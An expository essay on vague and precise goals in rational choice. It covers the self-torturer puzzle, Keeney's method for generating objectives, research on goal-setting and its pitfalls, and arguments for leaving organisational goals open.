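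Sergio Tenenbaum developed this view in his 2020 book *Rational Powers in Action*. *Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum, 2023) gives the example of someone who stops to listen to the radio while baking a cake. Another millisecond of listening never makes a difference, but if he keeps listening there will be no cake. Tenenbaum concludes that a person can be rational at every moment in a period but irrational over the whole period. He also defends settling for "enough", because he thinks there is no best option to find when goals are vague in this way. Simon's reason for settling was that searching takes time.

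### The comparison with a heap

The reasoning that leads the self-torturer to agony resembles the ancient *sorites* paradox, or paradox of the heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Repeating that step would show that a single grain is a heap. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that vague projects contain the same error.

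Elson's main example, which comes from Richard Tuck, is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones to guide him in the hills. One stone never seems to matter, so he puts off collecting the first until it is too late. Elson compares him with a second shepherd who needs exactly 15 stones. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and nightfall is ten hours away. The cairn is worth 200 units of utility, and the shepherd loses 4 units for each stone he moves because he misses a television programme. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then start, for a net gain of 200 − 60 = 140. Maximising utility at every step leads him to do this, because waiting is better until it would leave him time for only 14 stones.

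In the vague case, nobody can say exactly how many stones a cairn needs. But five stones are clearly not enough, so taking one stone from a cairn cannot always leave a cairn. Some philosophers think there is an exact minimum that nobody knows, and others think there is no fact about which number it is. On either view, waiting does not always maximise the shepherd's utility.

Tenenbaum and Raffman had anticipated the comparison. They said the self-torturer isn't looking for the boundary between bearable and unbearable pain, but judging whether each increase is worth the payment. Elson agrees, and applies the paradox to "this step is worth taking" instead. He illustrates this with a simplified model in which every step adds 5 units for the money, while the disutility of pain grows by about a third per step. His formulas give these figures:

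| Setting | Utility of money | Disutility of pain | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | **32.5** |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The man should stop at 10, because the next step adds almost 6 units of harm from pain and only 5 units of benefit from money. Budolfson compares this to how economists find the best level of pollution, which is the point where a further unit would start to do more harm than good.

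Real people's preferences are seldom so exact. Suppose the man's attitude to pain is vague, and the best setting could be anywhere from 300 to 400 depending on how it is made precise. Stopping at 200 or 500 is then definitely not best, but there is no fact about whether 340 is better than 350. Elson advises picking any setting in this borderline zone, just as Buridan's ass should have picked either haystack. If the edges of the zone are also unclear, the man can stop near the middle.

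So the man has to stop at some exact setting, but his goals don't have to determine which one, and an arbitrary choice within a suitable range is good enough. Elson can agree with Tenenbaum and Raffman on this, but they disagree about whether the man acts against his preferences when he stops. Elson admits that his account doesn't fully solve Quinn's original version. If a step makes no difference to how the man feels, it is hard to see why he should refuse $10,000 for it.

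### One step on its own

The main argument against Elson's view concerns people who face only one of the steps. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at a setting where the self-torturer might stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't feel. Surely he may accept. But according to standard decision theory, a step that makes someone worse off as part of a series also makes him worse off when he takes it alone. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, one injection doesn't threaten Barry's goal of a life relatively free of pain, so he isn't permitted to refuse it, although he would be if he expected a long series of such offers.

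Barry's case is less decisive than it looks, because he hasn't collected the self-torturer's earlier payments, so $100,000 may be worth more to him than to the self-torturer. Tenenbaum's post *Rational Powers in Action III* therefore assumes that the two are equally wealthy. Budolfson describes a stricter version, in which the agent starts at the best setting, with the money and pain that go with it, and knows that one more step will make things slightly worse by his own values. He thinks it might still seem permissible to take that step, because the gain is significant and the loss is not. He notes that many people would reject this reasoning, since it would also justify every further step up to setting 1,000.

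If the agent knows that the extra pain outweighs the money, he has a good reason to refuse, even though the loss is small. The intuition that he may accept probably comes from ordinary cases, where nobody has this knowledge. If Barry is in the borderline zone, Elson's account also doesn't clearly forbid him to accept.

The puzzle therefore shows that an agent will do badly if it asks at each step only whether one more would make a noticeable difference, not that vague goals are irrational. Elson would say that the agent has misjudged some of the steps, while Tenenbaum and Raffman would say that judging steps one at a time is the wrong test. In practice, the agent can avoid the problem by comparing whole courses of action. As Tenenbaum and Raffman point out, if the self-torturer had to choose one setting from the whole list at the start, he would never choose the last.

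### What makes a stopping point acceptable

If the man's preferences really are circular, then for every setting there is another that he prefers. "Acceptable" therefore can't mean that he prefers no other setting, and Tenenbaum takes it to mean "good enough". Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, finds this too weak. If the man considers setting 0 satisfactory but stopping at 20 would be great, it would be irrational for him to settle for 0.

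Andreou's solution is to distinguish ranking options against each other from placing them in categories such as "terrible", "satisfactory" and "great". The categories can have a clear order even when the preferences are circular. Low settings might be satisfactory, middle ones great and high ones terrible. If every option is worse than some other, an acceptable one must fall clearly within the highest category available. So if every option is either bad or terrible, a bad one is acceptable.

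Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, accepts that people use categories within a single goal, as when they judge a meal pretty good or superb. He doubts that they can always categorize combinations of different goals, and asks what would make a certain mixture of money and pain "great". On his account, the man might begin by wanting as much money as possible and no pain. When he finds he can't have both, he might revise his goals to a significant amount of money and no more than a little pain, and stop where he achieves both. These revised goals also rule out setting 0, so Tenenbaum's view may be closer to Andreou's than it appears. Budolfson suggests that the standard theory can explain Andreou's categories too, since the great settings could be those near the peak of the man's utility.

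Andreou also questions whether someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A person who turns on the oven to bake a cake is already making a cake, even if the kitchen burns down a minute later. In the same way, a writer who takes another evening off may already be frittering away her life, and this can make her irrational that evening even though the evening off does no harm by itself. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away one's life is more like killing someone, which nobody has done unless the victim dies. If the writer later returns to work and finishes the book, she was never frittering away her life. His reply seems too lenient towards a writer who doesn't intend to change, since one can criticise her habit before knowing how it will end. But even on Andreou's view, the evening off is irrational because of the longer pattern it belongs to.

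## How goals are made precise, and when they are left open

Comparing whole courses of action helps only if the agent knows what to look for in them. A writer who has set aside two years for a book may not have decided whether she wants many readers, good reviews or a better job. Ralph Keeney, co-author of the standard textbook on decisions with several goals, developed a procedure for turning loose wishes like hers into goals that can guide a choice:

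1. List everything the agent wants from the decision. Thinking about the good and bad points of particular options can help.
2. Ask why each goal on the list matters. If it matters because it serves another goal, add that goal and ask again. Continue until you reach *fundamental goals*, which the agent wants for their own sake in this decision.
3. Choose a measure for each fundamental goal.
4. Check that the measures leave out nothing important and count nothing twice.

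Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) explain in *Generating Objectives* that people use fundamental goals to compare options, while goals that are only means help them think of new ones.

Suppose the managers at McKean's firm list fast delivery, reliability, undamaged parts, low cost and a fleet of trucks. They want trucks because trucks are faster than rail. They want speed, reliability and undamaged parts because a customer's machine stands idle until a usable part arrives. They could go further and make profit the goal, since customers with idle machines buy elsewhere. But they would then have to predict how each delivery method affects sales, which McKean thought managers could seldom do with confidence. So it makes sense to stop at idle time and cost as the goals.

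They can measure idle time in days. Suppose a late delivery arrives two days late, and replacing a damaged part takes as long as a normal delivery. For rail, the average idle time is then 5 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.03 × 5 = 5.45 days.

| Option | Average idle time | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 5.45 days | $40 |
| Own trucks | 2.14 days | $70 |
| Air freight | 1.21 days | $160 |

Trucks save 3.31 days compared with rail for an extra $30, or about $9 a day. Air freight saves a further 0.93 days for another $90, or about $97 a day. The managers should therefore choose trucks if avoiding a day's idleness is worth between $9 and $97 to them, so they need only a rough trade-off rate.

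The procedure also prevents double counting. If the managers had given equal points to speed, reliability, low damage and low cost, three quarters of the points would have gone to idle time. It can also help the managers find new options, such as keeping common parts in a store near the customers. In the last step, they might notice that they also need a measure of mechanics' wasted time, since a late delivery wastes it if customers book a mechanic for the day a part is due.

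Quade (1981), in *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, describes an official who asks where to put a new medical centre. If the official's real goal is better health in the district, several neighbourhood clinics or a screening programme might achieve more. An analyst who took the request literally would never consider them.

Quade also warns against some common measures. Spending per pupil measures what goes into a school, and tonnes of rubbish collected per hour measures how hard the collectors work, but neither measures the quality of the result. Counting rat bites or fires in uncollected rubbish would be closer to what a city cares about, though each captures only part of it. The fire department in Wilmington, Delaware, wanted to reduce deaths and damage, but nobody knew exactly how these depended on where the fire engines were stationed, so its analysts used travel times instead.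 This was reasonable because shorter journeys are very likely to reduce deaths and damage, whereas spending more per pupil may not improve education.

### Goals people leave out

Even the first step, listing one's goals, is harder than it looks. In three experiments, Bond and colleagues asked business students to list their goals for a decision they knew well. The students then ticked the goals that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

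| Decision | Students | Relevant goals they had listed | Relevant goals they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of business school (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choice of business school (executives) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choice of summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students missed more than half of the goals they later ticked, including important ones. In the first experiment, 71 per cent had missed at least one of their five most important goals. The executives ranked their goals a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these executives, 35 per cent had missed the goal they ranked first. The students in the third experiment were choosing an internship at the time and had a week to think. On a nine-point scale, they rated the importance of the goals they had listed at 7.4 on average, and of those they had missed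 at 6.8.

To check whether students were simply ticking whatever sounded sensible, the researchers added a goal that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9. A more serious problem is that the master list contained overlapping goals. For internships, it included improving one's résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company, so a student who wrote down only one of these had arguably not forgotten the other two. The researchers didn't separate means from fundamental goals, so Keeney's second step might have reduced the number of omissions. They also acknowledge having no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

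Keeney had earlier interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software, which its parent company had assembled from about a dozen smaller firms. He asked what they wanted for the company, its customers, its shareholders, society and themselves. Their combined answers contained 39 specific goals, of which the average executive had mentioned 14, or 36 per cent. That percentage is less striking given that the average could have reached 100 per cent only if all 12 had given the same answers. But the executives agreed that the full list described what the company wanted, which is a good reason to ask more than one person.

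Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked students why they had overlooked some of their goals for choosing a poster. About half said they had focused on too few aspects of the choice, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

The researchers also sorted the goals from the 2008 experiments into four categories. In one experiment, students listed an average of 2.60 goals in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. If they had listed the same share of their goals in every category, the figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36. The researchers concluded that the students had thought too narrowly. But chance could explain much of the gap, because the researchers identified each student's fullest and emptiest categories from the answers. If a student has three relevant goals in each category and tosses a coin to decide whether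 to list each one, the average category will contain 1.5 listed goals, but the fullest will contain 2.35 on average and the emptiest 0.65.

The tests of prompts are more informative. In the largest test, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 goals for choosing an internship and then received one of six prompts. Five prompts began with a warning that people usually miss more than half their important goals but can find more if they think further.

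| Prompt | Goals added |
|---|---|
| Review your list, without the warning | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more goals | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more goals under four headings | 3.56 |

The students rated the added goals as highly as the original ones. In another experiment, students who saw four sample goals before they started missed 10.8 relevant goals, compared with 7.9 for students with no help. Bond and colleagues suggest that the examples fixed people's attention on similar goals. They advise people to make a list alone, try to double it, and only then look at anyone else's. This is sensible advice, but someone trying to think of nine more goals may split one goal into several, so checking for duplicates afterwards would help.

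### Deliberation about ends

Keeney's second step assumes that people already have fundamental goals and only need to uncover them. Some philosophers think deliberation can also shape these goals, although Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends and not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai argued in 1962 that deliberation does concern ends, because people choosing between means are usually weighing how each would affect other things they want. In the 1970s David Wiggins added that the hard part is often working out what would count as achieving an end. Henry Richardson developed this idea in a 1994 book, which describes how people *specify* an end by adding details such as when, where and how to pursue it.

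Specifying an end differs from finding a means to it. Suppose the firm's directors want to treat customers fairly when parts are scarce. They could fill the earliest orders first, or the most urgent ones. Each policy is an account of what fair treatment would be, rather than a cause of it in the way that trucks cause faster deliveries.

Critics can object that, without a further goal, no specification can be better than another:

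1. One specification can be better than another only by some standard.
2. If the standard is a further goal, such as keeping customers, the directors are only choosing a means to that goal.
3. If there is no further goal, the choice is arbitrary.

Richardson answers that a specification can be judged by how well it fits the agent's other goals and firmest judgments. Suppose the directors are sure they were right to send a pump to a flooded hospital ahead of earlier orders, and they also want to reduce their machines' idle time. Serving urgent cases first fits both the judgment and the goal, while serving customers in order fits neither. This gives the directors a reason for their choice, but it doesn't make fairness a means to coherence, since coherence isn't why they treat customers fairly.

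This is a good answer to step 3, but several specifications may fit equally well, and the directors then still have to pick one. An agent can also make its goals coherent by dropping any goal that conflicts with the others, so the directors could resolve a conflict between fairness and profit by giving up on fairness. Richardson's method therefore works best for agents who are confident of some judgments and willing to revise others to fit them.

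A critic might also say that the directors cared most about urgent cases all along and only now realized it. Whether this is true matters for a theory of what goals are but makes little difference to the directors, who have a more precise goal and a reason for it either way.

### Specific goals and effort

A precise goal may also affect how hard people work. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found in many experiments that people with specific, difficult goals did better than people told to "do your best". In a field study published in 1975, Latham and James Baldes studied logging-truck drivers who were loading about 60 per cent of the legal weight. Within a few months of being given a target of 94 per cent, the drivers were loading about 90 per cent, without any extra pay. The usual explanation is that people told to do their best can regard almost any result as good enough. The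 students who had to add at least nine goals fit this pattern. They added only about half that number on average, but still more than students with lower targets.

A target of 94 per cent is both more specific than "do your best" and more demanding than what the drivers had been doing, so these comparisons don't separate the effects of specificity and difficulty. Locke and three colleagues varied the two separately in 1989. More difficult goals raised performance, whereas more specific goals mainly made people's results more alike. For example, drivers told to load 90 per cent and drivers told to load between 80 and 100 per cent might average the same, but the second group's loads would vary more. The experiments therefore suggest that difficult goals increase effort and specific goals make results more predictable. They don't show that a vague goal always leads to less effort, or that meeting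 the target is worthwhile.

In 2009 Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman argued in "Goals Gone Wild" that specific goals can narrow people's attention, encourage cheating and excessive risks, and discourage learning. One of their examples was the Ford Pinto. Ford's management wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was ready for 1970. The Pinto met these goals, but its fuel tank was liable to catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind.

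According to *Goals Gone Wild*, a summary by the consultancy Korn Ferry, the critics advised companies to spell out acceptable levels of risk and ethical limits. They preferred *learning goals* to performance goals in complex and changing conditions. McKean's managers might ask their staff to find three causes of late deliveries instead of demanding that 98 per cent of deliveries arrive on time.

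Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied on anecdotes and a selective reading of the research, and that badly chosen goals don't discredit goal-setting. The Pinto case partly supports them. Ford's targets were precise about weight, price and date but omitted safety, and a vaguer price target would not have fixed that. But the critics may be right that precise targets make omissions more dangerous, since people concentrate on goals with numbers. They could also cite a 2004 study by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, which found that people given a specific target for solving word puzzles were more likely to overstate their results than people told to do their best, especially when they narrowly missed the target. The study shows that targets can encourage cheating, but not how often they do so in companies.

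In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described a related problem he called the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that this can be wise, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A university might reward research because it trusts its lecturers to teach well out of professional pride. That is reasonable if the trust is justified, but the university would have to look at the teaching to know whether it is.

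### Ambiguous goals in public bodies

Governments often state goals that are compatible with opposite policies. Quade quotes an example from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter about a city that wants to reduce speeding and also to punish as many speeders as it can. Police will catch more drivers if they hide beside the road, but deter more from speeding if they patrol in full view. An instruction to enforce the speed limit leaves that choice open. A target for fines would settle it, but probably in favour of hiding, even if the city cares more about accidents.

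Politicians have reasons to leave such goals ambiguous. Quade points out that an ambiguous goal appeals to more people, and that people often agree more easily on a programme than on its purpose. If one councillor wants a park for the children and another wants it to raise the value of nearby houses, they can both vote for it, but a debate about its purpose might lose one of the votes.

In *What Is a Rational Choice?*, Cazes describes how people trying to make government budgets more rational disagreed about whether to debate national goals. One school thought such debates produced either pious declarations or open conflict between systems of values. It preferred to debate only how to divide resources, which could lead to a consensus that was "perhaps hypocritical, but workable". The other school replied that nobody can make a decision more rational without knowing what it is for.

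Cazes thought both were partly right, so he proposed that analysts start with a broad function of government, such as physical health, and work down to results they can observe, such as curing people with curable diseases. They can then identify what this requires, including medical care, buildings, medicines and payments to patients who can't work, and find a measure and a cost for each. He admitted that the definitions would remain controversial. How a government defines alcoholism, for example, determines what its programme against alcoholism is supposed to achieve.

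In 2005, Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey studied whether ambiguous goals harm public bodies, using data on 115 American federal agencies. They estimated the ambiguity of each agency's goals mainly from official documents, for instance by counting how many of its performance targets concerned workload or subjective judgments instead of results. Agencies with more ambiguous goals tended to get worse performance ratings in a survey of federal employees.

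Measuring goal ambiguity from documents and performance from a survey was a good precaution, because discontented employees might otherwise have criticised both the goals and the results. But a correlation between the two can't show that the ambiguity caused the poor performance. Diplomacy is harder than sending out pension cheques, and success in it is also harder to define. Agencies that perform badly may also prefer goals that are hard to check. Even if clearer goals do help, an agency could make its documents look precise by adopting measures like tonnes of rubbish collected, without providing a better service.

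### Reasons to leave a goal open

Some analysts think it is a mistake to settle goals at the start. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, argued that there is no essential difference between means and ends. If so, an analyst who can help a firm choose between trucks and rail can also help it examine why it wants prompt deliveries. Hitch thought analysts had to clarify the goals they were trying to maximise rather than expect an outside authority to supply them. *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), a RAND paper about studies for the US Air Force, similarly describes good analysis as starting and ending with the Air Force's goals but sometimes refining them along the way.

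In Quade's account, the analyst starts with tentative goals, finds options that might achieve them, and estimates the consequences. The client looks at these consequences, including the unwelcome ones, and decides whether to revise the goals. The analyst then repeats the process. People may not know what they want until they have some idea of what they can get. Quade even thinks experienced analysts should be glad when a client's goals are hazy at first. If the client states precise goals before anyone has studied the problem, the goals will probably be faulty, and the analyst must either work towards them anyway or try to change them at the end.

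Two of Quade's examples suggest when this applies. New York's regional blood programme had the simple, widely accepted goal of having blood available whenever and wherever hospitals needed it. Reducing waste and cost came second. Quade thought this clarity contributed a great deal to the programme's success. In the Netherlands, people agreed that the Oosterschelde estuary needed protection from storm floods, but not on how much protection or what to sacrifice for it. The analysts kept the many other goals open so each group could judge the consequences for itself.

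*Guidance for Decision* (Schwarz, Bowen and colleagues, 1981) points out that decision-makers may not realise they have a goal until they are forced to choose. It suggests that analysts give conditional advice, such as recommending one option if the client cares most about a certain goal and another if two goals matter equally. The managers of McKean's firm could use the $9 and $97 limits in this way without first deciding exactly what a day's idleness is worth.

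This is a strong case against fixing goals too early, but not for keeping them vague. Quade's process is a way to make goals more precise, and he thought finding the right goal was more important than finding the best option.

In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March (1978) observed that a rational choice depends on two guesses, one about its future consequences and one about what the agent will want when they arrive. Decision theorists had studied the first guess much more than the second. He thought ambiguity about goals was often a form of intelligence rather than a defect to remove. For example, someone who doesn't yet enjoy classical music might take up the clarinet partly to find out whether she could come to love it. If she considered only her present tastes, she might never start.

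A defender of precise goals can reply that expected utility already allows for uncertainty about future preferences. Suppose the machinery firm thinks that in two years it is equally likely to care mostly about speed or mostly about cost. Buying trucks now would be worth 100 units of utility in the first case and 40 in the second, for an average of 70. Renting them would let the firm decide later and be worth 85 in either case. The firm should rent, and it can work this out without vague goals.

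The reply works less well for the clarinettist, because her choice will affect what she wants. If she takes lessons, she may become someone who would hate to have missed them, but if she doesn't, she may be content without music. To compare these outcomes, she has to judge them by either her present tastes or those she might acquire, and the formula doesn't specify which. March's argument seems strongest in cases like this one. It is weaker when a vague goal merely lets people avoid criticism. Cazes warned that people can use very general values to justify opposite policies, so an organisation that never defines its goals can always claim to have achieved them.

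A third reason to leave something out is that people may be unable to act on all their goals at once. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) contrasted Jensen's argument for a single objective with the practice of companies, some of which had 50 or 60 top-level performance measures. They built a computer model of an organisation whose members have several weakly related goals and can't accept a loss on one in exchange for a gain on another. With many goals, the members found hardly any changes that improved performance on all of them, so they stayed close to the status quo. The problem became worse when one person's decisions affected another's results.

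As a simplified example, suppose a proposed change is equally likely to help or harm each goal, and its effects on different goals are independent. With one goal, half of all changes are improvements. With five goals, only 1 in 32 helps all of them, and with ten goals, only 1 in 1,024 does.

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, three simple strategies did better than giving everyone the complete set of goals. Managers could concentrate on one goal, give each department a different goal, or pursue one goal at a time and change it periodically. McKean's firm, for example, might tell everyone to reduce cost, ask the transport department for speed and the workshop for quality, or pursue speed this year and low cost the next. The benefits of all three strategies extended to the full set of goals.

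The result depends on the assumption that nobody can make trade-offs. In the simplified calculation, a manager who knew what each goal was worth could add up the gains and losses, and would accept about half of all changes however many goals there were. The model is compatible with Jensen's view that managers need a way to settle conflicts, and suggests what they can do without one. It also supports incomplete goals rather than vague ones, since a department told to reduce cost has a clear instruction. The directors still need the complete list of goals to decide sensibly which to assign and when to change them, so the omissions that Bond and colleagues found would matter more among directors than among their staff.

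Drawing on his research on companies that pursue both profit and social benefit, Sengul gives them similar advice. When one activity produces both, as in a bakery that trains unemployed people, he recommends keeping the two goals together. When profit and social benefit come from separate activities that need different skills, as in a bookshop that also runs a free clinic, he recommends giving each goal to a specialised unit.
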